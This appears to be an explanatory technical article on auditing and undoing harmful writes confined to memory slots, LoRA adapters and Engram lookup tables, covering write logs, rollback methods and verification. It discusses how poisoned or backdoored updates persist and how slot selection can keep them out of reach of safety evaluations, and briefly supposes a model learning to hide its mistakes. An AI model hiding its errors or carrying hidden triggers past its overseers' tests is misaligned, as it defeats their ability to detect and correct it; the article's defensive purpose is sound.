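# Finding, inspecting and undoing harmful updates confined to memory slots and adapters

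## Confined updates and the four tasks of an audit

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most models stop learning once their developer releases them, but researchers in continual learning are trying to let them keep learning facts and skills during use. One family of methods stores whatever the model learns after release in a small, separate set of parameters and leaves the rest of the model frozen. This protects old abilities from new learning, but it can also preserve a false or dangerous lesson, because later learning rarely overwrites it. However, defenders may find it easier to find, read and delete a lesson confined to a few known parameters than one spread through billions of them.

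### Weights, slots and adapters

A model's weights are the numbers that fix how strongly its units act on one another. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how training sets them. Each weight starts at a random value. The training program draws an example from the data, uses a loss function to measure how far the model's prediction is from the right answer, and computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. For a language model, the right answer is usually the next piece of the text. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·(∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each gradient depends on the current weights, so every update reflects all the updates before it, which makes a single update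 hard to undo.

Most weights in an ordinary model, called dense weights, help process every input. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) attribute forgetting to this sharing of weights across inputs. A training step that stores a new fact also changes weights that older abilities depend on, and the resulting damage is called interference.

The remedy from Lin and colleagues uses a memory layer, which holds a large table of entries called slots, each with a key and a value. The layer turns its input into a query, finds the keys that best match it, and outputs a weighted average of their values. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the table had a million slots, and each of four lookup heads read 32 slots per token (a word or part of one). Training can then change the values in a few slots and freeze everything else. They choose these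 slots by how often the model reads them when processing the new text compared with ordinary text.

An adapter is a small removable set of weights that sits beside a frozen weight matrix. In the commonest form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, a layer that used to compute with the matrix W computes with W + BA. If W has d rows and n columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or n. Training changes only A and B. With d = n = 4,096 and r = 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 65,536. Take BA away and the layer is back at W exactly. (Developers sometimes add BA into W for good, to save computation, and then they need a saved copy to get back.)

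Slots and adapters are both isolated memory, meaning parameters that receive new learning while the dense weights stay frozen. A write is one training update that changes their values. A given slot affects the model's output on only some inputs, whereas an attached adapter alters its layer's output on practically every input. This probably explains much of the gap that Lin and colleagues measured. After they trained models on a stream of new trivia facts, scores on a separate question set, NaturalQuestions, fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% when it changed only selected slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports the same pattern for memory layers added to an already trained model. The model adapted quickly and forgot little, whereas full training taught it less and badly damaged its arithmetic reasoning.

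### Why a harmful write lasts

A harmful write makes the model state falsehoods or behave unsafely, whether somebody planted it or the model learned it by accident. If the write is stored in dense weights, later training keeps changing those weights and may weaken it, but a memory slot that later training never selects keeps its values. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that planted behaviour survived in full when later training froze parameters to protect earlier skills, and weakened when later training updated the whole model on new tasks alone.

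More evidence comes from research that had no safety purpose. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) collects reports of how many successive writes different designs can take. ROME, a method that edits facts directly in the dense weights, degrades a model after roughly 100 to 1,000 successive edits. WISE, which keeps its edits in a side memory, still worked after 3,000. The experiments followed different protocols, so according to the survey the results can be compared only by coarse orders of magnitude. All of these writes were meant to be useful, but gradient descent stores false sentences in the same way.

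The protection has a limit, which the survey puts as a load ratio:

ρ = I / (κM)

Here I is the information the memory must retain, in bits, M is the number of memory parameters, and κ is the number of bits one parameter can hold, about 2 by the estimate the survey cites. The survey's hypothesis is that interference stays near zero until ρ passes a critical value, after which new writes begin to destroy old ones. If that is right, a harmful write is most likely to survive in a memory with plenty of spare capacity, which is the kind a developer would want to build. Learning about unrelated subjects would not overwrite it there, but a later correction on the same subject would probably read the same slots and could overwrite them.

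### Two verdicts on memory held in weights

The defenders' case starts from the same facts. If everything a model has learned since release is stored in known memory slots or in one adapter, a defender can compare those parameters with a saved copy, switch them off to see how the model's behavior changes, and delete them without altering the rest of the model.

Recent surveys of memory for AI agents give less reason for optimism about memory stored as weights. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, describe such memory as opaque to inspection, attribution and deletion. They say the field lacks "a parametric substrate with a delete", meaning a way to trace a behaviour to the update that produced it and revert that update without replaying the whole training history. None of the weight-based systems they reviewed offered this. Rollback is rare in other kinds of memory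 too, since only 27 of the 435 works in their corpus, which also covers text stores and databases, expose any rollback mechanism. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, illustrates the problem by asking where in the weights a user's birthday is stored. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, also find memories held in parameters or hidden states harder to inspect, edit and trace to their sources than explicit records.

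These verdicts and the defenders' case rest on different comparisons. The surveys mostly compare weights with text files and database rows, whose entries a person can read and delete. By that standard, a slot holding 1,024 unlabelled numbers is opaque. The defenders compare a confined update with a change to every weight in the model, and on that comparison the surveys partly agree with them. Ding and colleagues allow that a bad update is "at least contained" in two systems that write experience into LoRA modules, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* attributes the difficulty to experience that has become distributed across weights. None of the surveys tested whether confinement makes a bad update easier to find.

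A 2026 forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, draws a different distinction, between bounded, legible updates and unbounded, inscrutable ones, and argues that the risks of continual learning are much more severe with the latter. An update process is unbounded if it can carry the model arbitrarily far from the version that was safety-tested before release. Updates are legible if an overseer can read them, for example by seeing a change in the model's goals in a text file. According to the post, weight updates will probably be inscrutable but could be interpretable, and both distinctions are matters of degree. Confinement only partly meets these criteria. It makes memories easy to remove when a model has drifted too far, but it restricts which numbers can change without limiting how far behaviour can change, and it doesn't by itself make those numbers readable.

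### The four tasks

A defender must locate the harmful write, inspect what it does, remove it, and verify the removal.

Locating a harmful update means finding one write among what may be thousands. The most direct help is a write log, which records what data changed which parameters, when, and by how much. Without a log, the defender has to infer the harmful write from the parameters and from how the model uses them. One measure of use is a slot's access count, the number of times the model reads the slot while processing some text. The count shows that the slot is in use, but not who wrote to it.

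Inspection comes before deletion because a write is rarely entirely harmful. One training batch can mix a falsehood with accurate facts, and several batches can have changed the same slot. Of the four tasks, removal has the most competing methods, and verification is the easiest to get wrong without noticing.

The difficulty of the tasks depends on what the defender knows at the outset. A developer who learns that a particular document was fraudulent already knows the bad data and can use a write log to look up the updates it caused. In other cases, a user reports one dangerous answer and nobody knows where it came from. *Delta-Influence* (2024) addresses this situation by using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, to trace abnormal behaviour to the poisoned data from as little as one affected test example. *Corrective Machine Unlearning*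 (2024) defines an intermediate problem, in which the developer has identified only a fraction of the manipulated data and the rest continues to do harm.

The starting point also changes what counts as success. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two goals that earlier work had conflated. Let 𝒜(D) be the model that a training procedure 𝒜 produces from a dataset D, and let S be the examples to forget. Untraining aims at 𝒜(D ∖ S), the model trained without those examples. Unlearning, in the paper's sense, aims at 𝒜(D ∖ S_full), where S_full contains every example of the behaviour that S illustrates. Suppose three documents in the training data assert that a toxic plant is edible, and the defender knows of only one. Perfectly untraining that document satisfies a request to delete it, but fails as a safety repair if the model still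 recommends the plant because of the other two.

Usage of the term "machine unlearning" is not settled. *Position* (2026), a paper on the term, would reserve it for deleting a precisely specified dataset, a goal that Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. "Exact unlearning" follows this dataset sense and means leaving the model as if it had never trained on the deleted data.

### Three kinds of rollback

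Rollback returns parameters to a state without a given write. There are three ways to do it, and they can give three different answers.

In a simple example, a slot holds a single number that starts at 0, and each write moves it halfway to a target. A harmful write with target 8 moves it from 0 to 4. A good write with target 2 then moves it from 4 to 3. The defender now discovers the harmful write.

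| Kind of rollback | What the defender does | Value of the slot |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Restores the copy saved before the harmful write | 0 |
| Subtraction | Takes the logged change of the harmful write, +4, away from the present value: 3 − 4 | −1 |
| Replay | Starts again from 0 and applies only the good write: 0 + ½(2 − 0) | 1 |

Replay gives the value the slot would have had without the harmful write. Restoring the snapshot removes all of the harm, but also removes the good write. Subtraction gives a value that no sequence of good writes would have produced, because the good write depended on the harmful one. The good write moved the slot down by 1 from 4, but would have moved it up by 1 from 0. It had therefore already undone half of the harmful change, so subtracting the logged 4 removes more than the 2 that remained.

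Subtraction nevertheless has serious advocates. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed keeping a list of which examples went into which batches, together with the parameter change from each batch. On a deletion request the model's owner subtracts the changes from the affected batches:

θ′ = θ − Σ Δ_b

where θ stands for the present parameters and Δ_b for the change that batch b made. They say plainly that a model trained on batches b₀, b₁ and b₂, with b₁ then undone, is not the model that b₀ and b₂ alone would have given. In their experiments with image classifiers the discrepancy did little harm when few batches were involved; with more, the model needed some retraining to recover. They also concede that the stored changes take up a great deal of space.

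Confinement helps with both problems. When Lin and colleagues taught their model single facts, each step changed at most 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each, so a complete log entry would hold about half a million numbers. A step of full training on a model of the same size changes 1.3 billion. If no later write touches the harmful slot, the disagreement in the example also disappears, because the slot stays at 4 and all three methods return it to 0.

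Writes to separate slots are still not fully independent. In the same design, every slot that an input reads contributes to the model's output, including slots held fixed during training. A later write to a neighbouring slot may therefore have compensated for the harmful one, and that compensation remains after the harmful slot is cleaned. An adapter multiplies its two matrices, B and A, so the effect of a logged change to B on the layer depends on A, which may have changed since.

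Replay avoids these errors but requires more computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation by saving the model's state before each new portion of data, so that retraining can start from the last state saved before the deleted example was used. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that logs the order of the data, the random seeds and the learning rates during training. On a deletion request, it reruns training from a clean checkpoint with the deleted examples at zero weight. On Pythia 2.8B, a language model, it matched a separately run reference in all 2,775,208,960 elements after deleting a random 5% of the data. The match had to include the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past gradients, because two models with equal weights but different averages will learn differently if training continues. A snapshot of slot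 values alone would therefore be incomplete wherever the optimizer keeps such averages. Deletions scattered through the training run can require nearly a full replay.

### Checking that the write is gone

Asking the model the question that exposed the problem is a weak check, because the model can stop giving an answer while the data still influences it. *Position* criticizes many benchmarks for rewarding this outcome. It calls instead for comparing the model with one retrained without the data, or with a clearly stated stand-in for that retrained model, and for testing abilities that the model derived from the data. A relearning test provides a different kind of evidence. The defender retrains the model briefly and checks whether the removed content returns unusually fast. Abdullah X cites work by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which language models quickly recovered behaviour they had apparently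 forgotten.

Inspecting the final parameters also cannot prove that a given document played no part in producing them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no example in common can lead to the same weights, up to small errors at each step. The paper therefore concludes that an auditor must check the removal procedure.

For isolated memory, part of that check is easy. A defender who has restored a snapshot can compare every value to show that the frozen weights never changed and that the slots and the optimizer match the saved copy. The auditor must still establish that the copy predates the harmful write, which requires records kept at the time. Abdullah X states that his guarantee holds only if the original run kept the log and a clean checkpoint, and that his method cannot reconstruct them afterwards.

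## Sparse memory finetuning: finding a write from slot access counts

Sparse memory finetuning, Lin and colleagues' method, generates part of such a record automatically. Before each write, the training program uses access counts to list the slots it will change. If a developer saved this list and the slots' old values, a defender could trace a bad answer back to the writes that might have caused it.

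### From a token to its slots

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced some of the feed-forward networks with memory layers and saw the largest gains on factual questions. Lin and colleagues replaced one, in layer 12 of 22. The layer computes its query by multiplying the token's internal representation x, a row of numbers, by a learned matrix, and it scores each key by its dot product with the query. It turns the k highest scores into positive weights sᵢ that add up to 1, so the average of the chosen values vᵢ is y = Σ sᵢvᵢ. A gate then scales each entry of y up or down depending on x, and a final matrix produces the output:

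output = (y ⊙ silu(xW₁))W₂

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and silu(z) = z·sigmoid(z).

Because of the gate, a slot can have a high access count and still contribute almost nothing to the output.

Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow. Berges and colleagues therefore use product keys, an older technique that splits the query in half and compares each half with its own table of about a thousand half-keys. A slot's address is a pair of half-keys, and its score is the sum of the two half-key scores, so about 2,000 comparisons replace a million. Each half-key belongs to about a thousand slots, so changing one would redirect reads across all of them. Sparse memory finetuning trains only the values, which leaves every slot's address unchanged.

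Each of the 4 lookup heads reads 32 slots per token, for a total of 128 reads. The paper at one point gives 1,024 reads per token, which conflicts with its own calculation of 32 × 4.

### Choosing the slots to train

When Lin and colleagues teach the model a fact, a training batch holds 64 sequences of 64 tokens. A full batch therefore makes 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 reads. (The researchers pad short sentences to equal length and ignore reads at the padding, so the real totals are lower.)

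Many of these reads go to general-purpose slots. In a blog post on the method, *The Continual Learning Problem* (2025), Jessy Lin imagines a model that reads slots 53, 6111 and 9235 after the words "Barack Obama was". Some of these slots may store something about Obama, and others may help predict the words that follow "was". Overwriting a general-purpose slot would cause interference.

The method separates the two kinds with TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to find the words that set one document apart from others. For slot i it is

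score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, |B| is the number of background batches, and n(i) is the number of background batches that read slot i at least once. The background in the main experiments was 1,000 random batches of DCLM, a collection of general pretraining text. Two illustrative slots show how the score works:

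| | Slot A | Slot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads in the current batch | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of the 524,288 reads | 0.0038 | 0.0153 |
| Background batches that read it, of 1,000 | 5 | 990 |
| Logarithm | 5.12 | 0.010 |
| Score | 0.0195 | 0.00015 |

Slot A scores about 127 times higher than slot B, although the batch reads slot A only a quarter as often. The program sorts the slots by score and trains only the top t.

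For the fact experiment, Lin and colleagues rephrased 1,000 trivia questions as statements and taught them to the model one at a time. Each batch consisted of paraphrases of a single statement, so each write contained one fact, and t = 500 was enough. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, one at a time, with t = 10,000. In the fact experiment, training only the selected slots lowered the model's NaturalQuestions score far less than LoRA or full training did.

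Most of the benefit depends on how the slots are selected. Training every slot that a batch read made the model forget much more. Ranking slots by raw counts, without the background term, taught the facts about as well at t = 500 but caused more forgetting. At t = 50, it did worse on both learning and forgetting. For a defender, this is useful evidence that the score finds slots tied to the new text.

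### Core sets

Lin and colleagues also asked how many slots a fact occupies. The model reads different slots for different paraphrases of a statement, so they defined a fact's core set as the slots it reads for all the paraphrases and for the test question. Core sets typically held 100 to 500 slots.

Training far fewer slots than the core set contained was often enough for a correct answer, and the paper gives three examples. For the length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban, the core set had 477 slots, and training 25 was enough. For the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, the figures were 169 and 25. For the first US-born winner of golf's British Open, they were 193 and 100. Part of the surplus is probably general-purpose slots, which the model would read for any English sentence on the subject and which therefore end up in the intersection.

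Computing the core set requires the test question, which isn't available during training. But the slots that TF-IDF picked tended to fall at the same places in the sentence as the core set, often at the edges of names. The researchers judged this by eye on a sample of questions, and Lin calls the analysis very basic in the post.

Resetting 25 slots may not be enough for a defender to remove a fact. Training 25 slots was enough to write one when the program could train no others, but a write with t = 500 spreads the change over 500 slots, and the remaining 475 may still carry the answer.

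### Two follow-ups on a small public model

Lin and colleagues trained their model with a memory layer from the start, which few developers could afford to do. Two 2026 papers by the same four researchers instead added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small public model. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* replaced three feed-forward networks with memory layers, then used a round of general training to repair the damage. The researchers recorded which slots the model read for each batch by attaching a hook, a small piece of code that runs whenever the model uses a given component. A defender could use the same hook to record which slots the model reads during a suspicious conversation.

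Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, found that replacing the original network with a memory did lasting harm, raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 26%. They got better results by keeping the original network and adding the memory's output, multiplied by a small factor α, to the network's output. After training on medical exam questions, this version gained 2.5 percentage points on the exam and lost 0.4 points on TriviaQA. LoRA gained 4.6 points on the exam and lost about 6 on TriviaQA, and full training gained 5.4 and lost 9.3.

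The additive design also lets a defender turn the memory off by setting α to zero, which makes the model compute exactly what it did before the memory was attached. The defender could therefore check in one run whether a bad answer depends on the memory. The model of Lin and colleagues has no such setting, because its memory layer replaced a feed-forward network and holds knowledge from the original training.

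Both follow-ups also tried a different score, based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ. Gupta and colleagues' version compares a slot's share of reads in the batch with its share in the background, whereas TF-IDF considers only whether a background batch reads the slot at all. Neither score performed consistently better. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the new score keeps updating the same heavily read slots, which would make it harder to separate one write from another in a log.

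### The method in reverse

The method below for auditing a bad answer is derived from the published design. Lin and colleagues did not propose it, and no published experiment appears to have run it on trained slots. Lin's post lists editing and localizing the contents of slots as future work.

Suppose a fraudulent web page taught the model that the cat in *Rising Damp* was called Moscow, and a user reports the answer. The developer has kept a write log with the source text of each write, the slots it changed, and their previous values.

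1. The defender runs the whole conversation, including the bad answer, through the model and records every slot it reads. If the conversation is 20 tokens long, that makes at most 20 × 128 = 2,560 slots.
2. The defender looks up these slots in the write log and ranks the writes by how many of them each one changed.
3. For the highest-ranked write, the defender restores all the slots it changed to their earlier values and asks the question again, in the original words and in several paraphrases.
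4. If the bad answer has gone and related facts are intact, the defender keeps the reset and checks the source text for other false claims. Otherwise, the defender undoes the reset and tries the next write.

Two features of the design help with the search. The weights below the memory layer never change, and neither do the keys, so the same text always reads the same slots. The defender can reconstruct the reads months later without having logged them. (With several memory layers, as in the two follow-ups, a write to a lower layer can change which slots a higher one reads, and the defender would need the version of the model that gave the answer.)

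The other feature is that training changed only the slot values. If a write caused the answer, the conversation must have read at least one slot that the write changed. If the log is complete and the conversation read none of the changed slots, that would rule out the writes and suggest an older cause, such as the original training data.

The ranking should also separate the write that taught the false name from unrelated writes. If slots were scattered at random in a table of about a million, an unrelated write to 500 slots would share on average 2,560 × 500 / 1,048,576 ≈ 1.2 slots with the conversation. The write that taught the false name would probably share dozens. But writes about the same series or other television cats would also score well above chance, so the defender should expect a short list of candidates.

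In step 3, the defender restores the slots' old values rather than setting them to zero, because a slot may also hold knowledge from the original training. The reset has to cover every slot in the write, including those the model didn't read in this conversation, because it may read them when given a paraphrase.

Experiments on memories outside the weights support parts of the procedure. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that keeps facts in an external store. After its developers deleted entries, the model passed TOFU, a benchmark that checks whether a model's behaviour on the forgotten examples is statistically distinguishable from that of a model that was never trained on them. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the remove-and-rerun idea on the text memories of AI agents. Combined with a check for inconsistent entries, it cut the success rate of a poisoning attack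 on GPT-4o from 70% to 0%, but the attack succeeded 60% of the time once a quarter of the entries were poisoned.

### The cost of an undo record

To undo a write, the developer must have saved the old values of the slots it changed. For 500 slots of 1,024 numbers, at two bytes per number, that takes about 1 MB per step, plus about 2 KB for the slot addresses. At the same precision, a copy of the whole model would take about 4.7 GB. The 1.3-billion-parameter base accounts for 2.6 GB of this, and the memory pool, which adds another billion parameters according to Lin's post, accounts for about 2.1 GB. The dense weights never change, so they need to be copied only once, and it is fairer to compare the saved slots with a fresh copy of the memory pool alone.

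Undo records save less space as writes accumulate. A thousand facts produce about 1 GB of records, and after about 2,100 steps the records are as large as a copy of the table. In the document experiment, with 10,000 slots per step, each record would be about 20 MB. One step for each of the 1,824 passages would produce about 37 GB of records, as much as 17 copies of the table. A developer who trains on long documents would save space by copying the whole table at intervals instead, but would then have to replay the writes made since the last copy.

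A log for replay can be small because it stores no parameter values. Abdullah X measured his at 4.1 MB for a run of 20,256 examples on Pythia 2.8B, or 0.037% of the size of a checkpoint. But by his calculation, removing one bad example at a random point in the run means repeating half the run on average, and removing twenty scattered examples means repeating 95% of it. An undo record lets the developer reverse a single write without training, provided no later write has changed the same slots.

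An undo record saves more storage over a full copy as the memory grows. Berges and colleagues built a memory with 64 million slots and 128 billion parameters, or about 2,000 parameters per slot. A record of 500 slots would take about 2 MB, while a copy of the whole table would take 256 GB.

### Reads and causes

The overlap between a conversation and a write shows only that the write could have affected the answer. The conversation may give a changed slot a tiny weight, the gate may suppress it, or the change may have affected the answer in some other way. A defender could rank writes better with one extra backward pass, which gives the gradient gᵢ of the log-probability of the bad answer with respect to each slot value. If a write changed slot i by Δᵢ, then Σᵢ gᵢ·Δᵢ estimates how much the write raised that log-probability. The estimate assumes small changes, but Lin and colleagues trained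 with learning rates of 2 and 5, so the defender would still need the reset and rerun to determine whether the write caused the bad answer.

Even the rerun can miss a cause. If two fraudulent pages made the same claim, the log contains two harmful writes, and either may be enough to produce the bad answer. Resetting them one at a time would then leave the answer unchanged, and a careless defender would conclude that neither write was responsible. Comparing the probability of the bad answer before and after each reset would reveal some of these cases, because resetting a partial cause often lowers the probability without changing the reply. The defender can also reset the top candidates together and then restore them one by one.

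### Slots that ordinary tests rarely read

TF-IDF favours slots that the model seldom reads when processing general text. This protects old abilities but also makes ordinary evaluations more likely to miss new learning. Slot A in the example appears in 5 of 1,000 background batches. If a safety evaluation resembled the background text, the model would have a 61% chance of never reading the slot in 100 batches (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

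Stable scores on old benchmarks are weak evidence that a write was harmless, because the method chooses slots so that those scores will hardly change, whatever the new text contains. A backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger phrase, is especially likely to leave the scores stable, because the trigger would probably make the model read slots that it seldom reads for ordinary text.

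The choice of background text can make the problem worse. Lin and colleagues found that using NaturalQuestions itself as the background worked about as well as using general text. Similarly, a developer trying to protect a model's safety training might use the company's safety tests as the background. The program would then direct new writes to slots the model rarely reads during those tests, making the tests less likely to detect a harmful write.

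However, developers can also use access counts to find gaps in their evaluation suite. They can list the slots that have changed since release, run the suite, and check which of those slots were never read. Code coverage tools use the same idea to find parts of a program that tests never run. The developers could then use the source text in the write log to write prompts that reach the untested slots.

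Counting slot reads during real use would also give a rough idea, after an incident, of how often the model had read the harmful slots since the write. *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval* (Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke, 2026) describes a document-search model that keeps a running count of reads for each slot and uses it to protect frequently read slots from later updates. These counts would not cover everything that model learned, because it also adapts its other weights to each new set of documents before it updates the slots.

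### Reused slots and leftover momentum

An undo record works cleanly only if the slot has not been written to since. If a thousand writes each change 500 slots in a table of about a million, that makes 500,000 changes, or roughly one for every two slots, though changes for facts on related subjects will be concentrated in the same slots. The additive model of Gupta and colleagues has only 16,384 slots in each memory layer and changes 512 of them per step. Over the roughly 11,250 steps of their training run, the average slot would have changed about 350 times.

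When writes overlap, the three kinds of rollback give different results, and the defender must again choose between them. If a later write touched the same slots as the harmful one, its undo record contains the harmful values, and restoring that record would bring the falsehood back. A defender who removes a harmful write must also correct or delete these later records. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) finds a related problem in hashed lookup tables, where a later write to a shared row changes what older inputs read from it.

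Keeping track of writes is harder still if the model writes to its memory during use. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) proposes a design in which the model updates slots after each chunk of text it reads. When several tokens write to one slot, the program averages their gradients, so the final value doesn't reveal what each token contributed. The updates also change the keys, so the same question may later read different slots.

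The optimizer can also make the log an unreliable record of which slots changed. Abdullah X points out that AdamW, a common optimizer that keeps running averages and shrinks the weights slightly at each step, can change weights even when their gradient is zero. Lin and colleagues began with AdamW but switched to SGD because the model then forgot less. The switch also helps an auditor, because plain SGD moves each weight only by its current gradient and so leaves a slot with no gradient unchanged.

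Gupta and colleagues trained with AdamW and protected the unselected slots by setting their gradients to zero. In a standard implementation this would not freeze them completely, because a slot selected at one step would keep moving over the following steps while the running average of its gradient decayed. With the usual averaging factor of 0.9, about nine tenths of the movement caused by a single gradient would happen after the step that produced it. A log of selected slots would omit that movement or attribute it to the wrong writes. If a defender reset the slot without clearing its running average, the slot might also drift back towards the harmful value. To log writes reliably, a defender would have to compare the values before and after each step for every slot that could still be moving, which removes much of the saving.

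### Facts and other lessons

Everything known about where these writes go comes from small models learning facts or exam answers. Lin and colleagues present fact learning as a starting point and name coding and reasoning as the next tests. Core sets make sense for a fact because it has paraphrases and a question it answers. A harmful lesson may have neither. For example, a model that learns to hide its mistakes, or to help with dangerous requests from anyone who claims to be a researcher, can do so in conversations with few words in common.

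Such a lesson might be hard to store, because behaviour that shows up across many subjects seems to need slots the model reads for many texts, and TF-IDF gives those slots low scores. It might also spread over thousands of rarely read slots, a few for each subject in the training data, so that a defender who traced a single bad answer would find only a small part of the damage. No published experiment shows which of these happens.

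## DeepSeek's Engram: lookup tables with computable addresses

In sparse memory finetuning, the slots a token reads depend on learned keys and on the token's internal representation, so a defender has to run the model to find them. Engram makes this unnecessary because the last few tokens of the text determine which rows the model reads from a set of large tables. Cheng, Tian and colleagues, a group at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (January 2026). They reasoned that much of language consists of names and set phrases, which an ordinary model has to reconstruct through several layers of computation.

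### From a phrase to its rows

Engram's slots are the rows of its tables. The model first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, so "Apple" and "apple" count as one. At each position, it then takes the last two tokens, the last three and, in some versions, the last four. A hash function, a fixed calculation that scrambles the token numbers, turns each sequence into a row number.

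A table with a row for every possible sequence would be impossibly large, so many sequences share each row. To limit the confusion, the model uses several hash functions, called heads, each with its own table. Two sequences that share a row in one table will almost never share one in the others. The model joins all the retrieved vectors into a single vector e and computes a gate:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

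Here h is the token's internal representation, which has d entries, W_K is a learned matrix, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The module multiplies e by a second learned matrix, W_V, scales the product by α, and adds it to h. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, the gate α should be close to zero.

DeepSeek (2026) built Engram into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model it released in September. Engram has 196 billion parameters, and the rest of the model has 552 billion. Engram is split into two modules, one near the start of the model's 40 layers and one near the middle. Each module looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens, using eight heads for each length, and each head has a table of about 16 million rows. That makes 48 tables (2 modules × 3 lengths × 8 heads), and the model reads one row from each at every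 position. Each row holds 256 parameters, so the tables hold 48 × 16 million × 256, or about 196.6 billion.

DeepSeek filled these tables in pretraining, along with the other weights. The tables serve as isolated memory only when someone writes new facts into them after release, which so far has happened only in research.

The tables store much of this model's factual knowledge. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set them to zero in *Let the Gate Decide*, the model's score on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works, fell by 36.8 points, more than two thirds of its original value. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

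Other models barely use their lookup tables. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models with the same kind of memory in which the average gate after pretraining was never above 0.0031. Deleting the tables left how well they predicted text almost unchanged. A defender should therefore start by switching the memory off, as with an additive memory layer.

### Tracing from text to rows and back

A defender who has a fraudulent document or a reported conversation can compute every row the model would look up for that text, using an ordinary processor and without loading the model. For a 20-token conversation, that is at most 960 rows. Neither words more than three tokens back nor later writes to the table affect an address. Even with several memory layers, the addresses stay the same as long as the developer keeps the same tokenizer and hash functions.

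A write to a known address also stays local. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, trained four small Engram models, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters, and wrote personal facts into them by changing about 16 rows per fact. In tests with 16 facts, the write changed the model's internal state at the end of the trigger phrase and left every other position in the sentence bit-for-bit identical. Li's server also rolls back the write on every request. It saves the original rows, writes in the user's rows, runs the model, and restores the originals. A user's rows for 100 facts take up about 88 KB of storage.

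A defender without a write log could also work backward from changed rows to the text that looks them up, though no published audit appears to have tried this. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can compare a modified model with the original and list the rows that differ. According to Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 99,092 distinct tokens after merging, which makes about 9.8 billion possible pairs. The defender can hash every pair and keep those whose eight rows have all changed. Even if 10,000 rows had changed in every table, an unrelated pair would practically never pass this test.

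There are about 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, too many to try one by one, but the defender can put each of the 99,092 tokens in front of a recovered pair and test the results, then extend recovered triples to four tokens in the same way. If a write changed only the rows for sequences longer than two tokens, the defender would have to hash phrases from real text instead, which works only if the right phrase is among them.

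This search would produce a list of phrases, such as "Rising Damp", that show what the write was about. The defender would still have to run the model on prompts containing those phrases to find out what the model learned from it.

### Shared rows and changing gates

A two-token table has 16 million rows for 9.8 billion possible pairs, so about 600 pairs share each row, although most of these pairs never occur in real text. Writing to one pair's eight rows therefore also affects about 4,900 other pairs, each through just one of the 24 rows read for it in that module. Because the rows are shared, here too the defender should restore their old values rather than set them to zero.

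One remedy is to give common phrases rows of their own. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) tests a design that does this for the 100,000 most frequent pairs, which cover about 55% of the two-token lookups in training. The design would help an auditor less than the 55% suggests, because the model relies on the memory least for common phrases. Chen and colleagues counted how often the model read each row on a large sample of text, then estimated how much each lookup mattered when the model answered PopQA questions. In one module, rows with more than 1,000 reads served 32% of the two-token lookups but accounted for only 3.8% of the importance. Rows that were never read in the sample served 14% of the lookups and accounted for 23% of the importance. False claims about obscure people or products would probably sit in rows like these, which phrases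 would still have to share. Raw access counts can therefore badly mislead a defender who uses them to decide which rows matter.

The gate makes it even harder to judge a row's influence from its address. Chen and colleagues measured the gate energy, which is the sum of the squares of the four gates this model computes at each position, for one row that the model reads for the words "a good". The energy was 0.0456 in a sentence about the key to a good holiday and 0.0008 in one about a good and clear reason, a 57-fold difference even though the row's stored numbers were the same.

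A defender also can't rely on gates measured before the write, because the gate depends on the retrieved vector and changing a row can open it. In Li's largest model, writing a fact raised the average gate at the trigger phrase from 0.02 to 0.99. The defender can find the rows without the model, but has to run the modified model to learn whether they caused the answer. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed a planted behaviour by restoring clean row values. However, checking only the rows misses changes to the weights that read them.

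### EngramEdit

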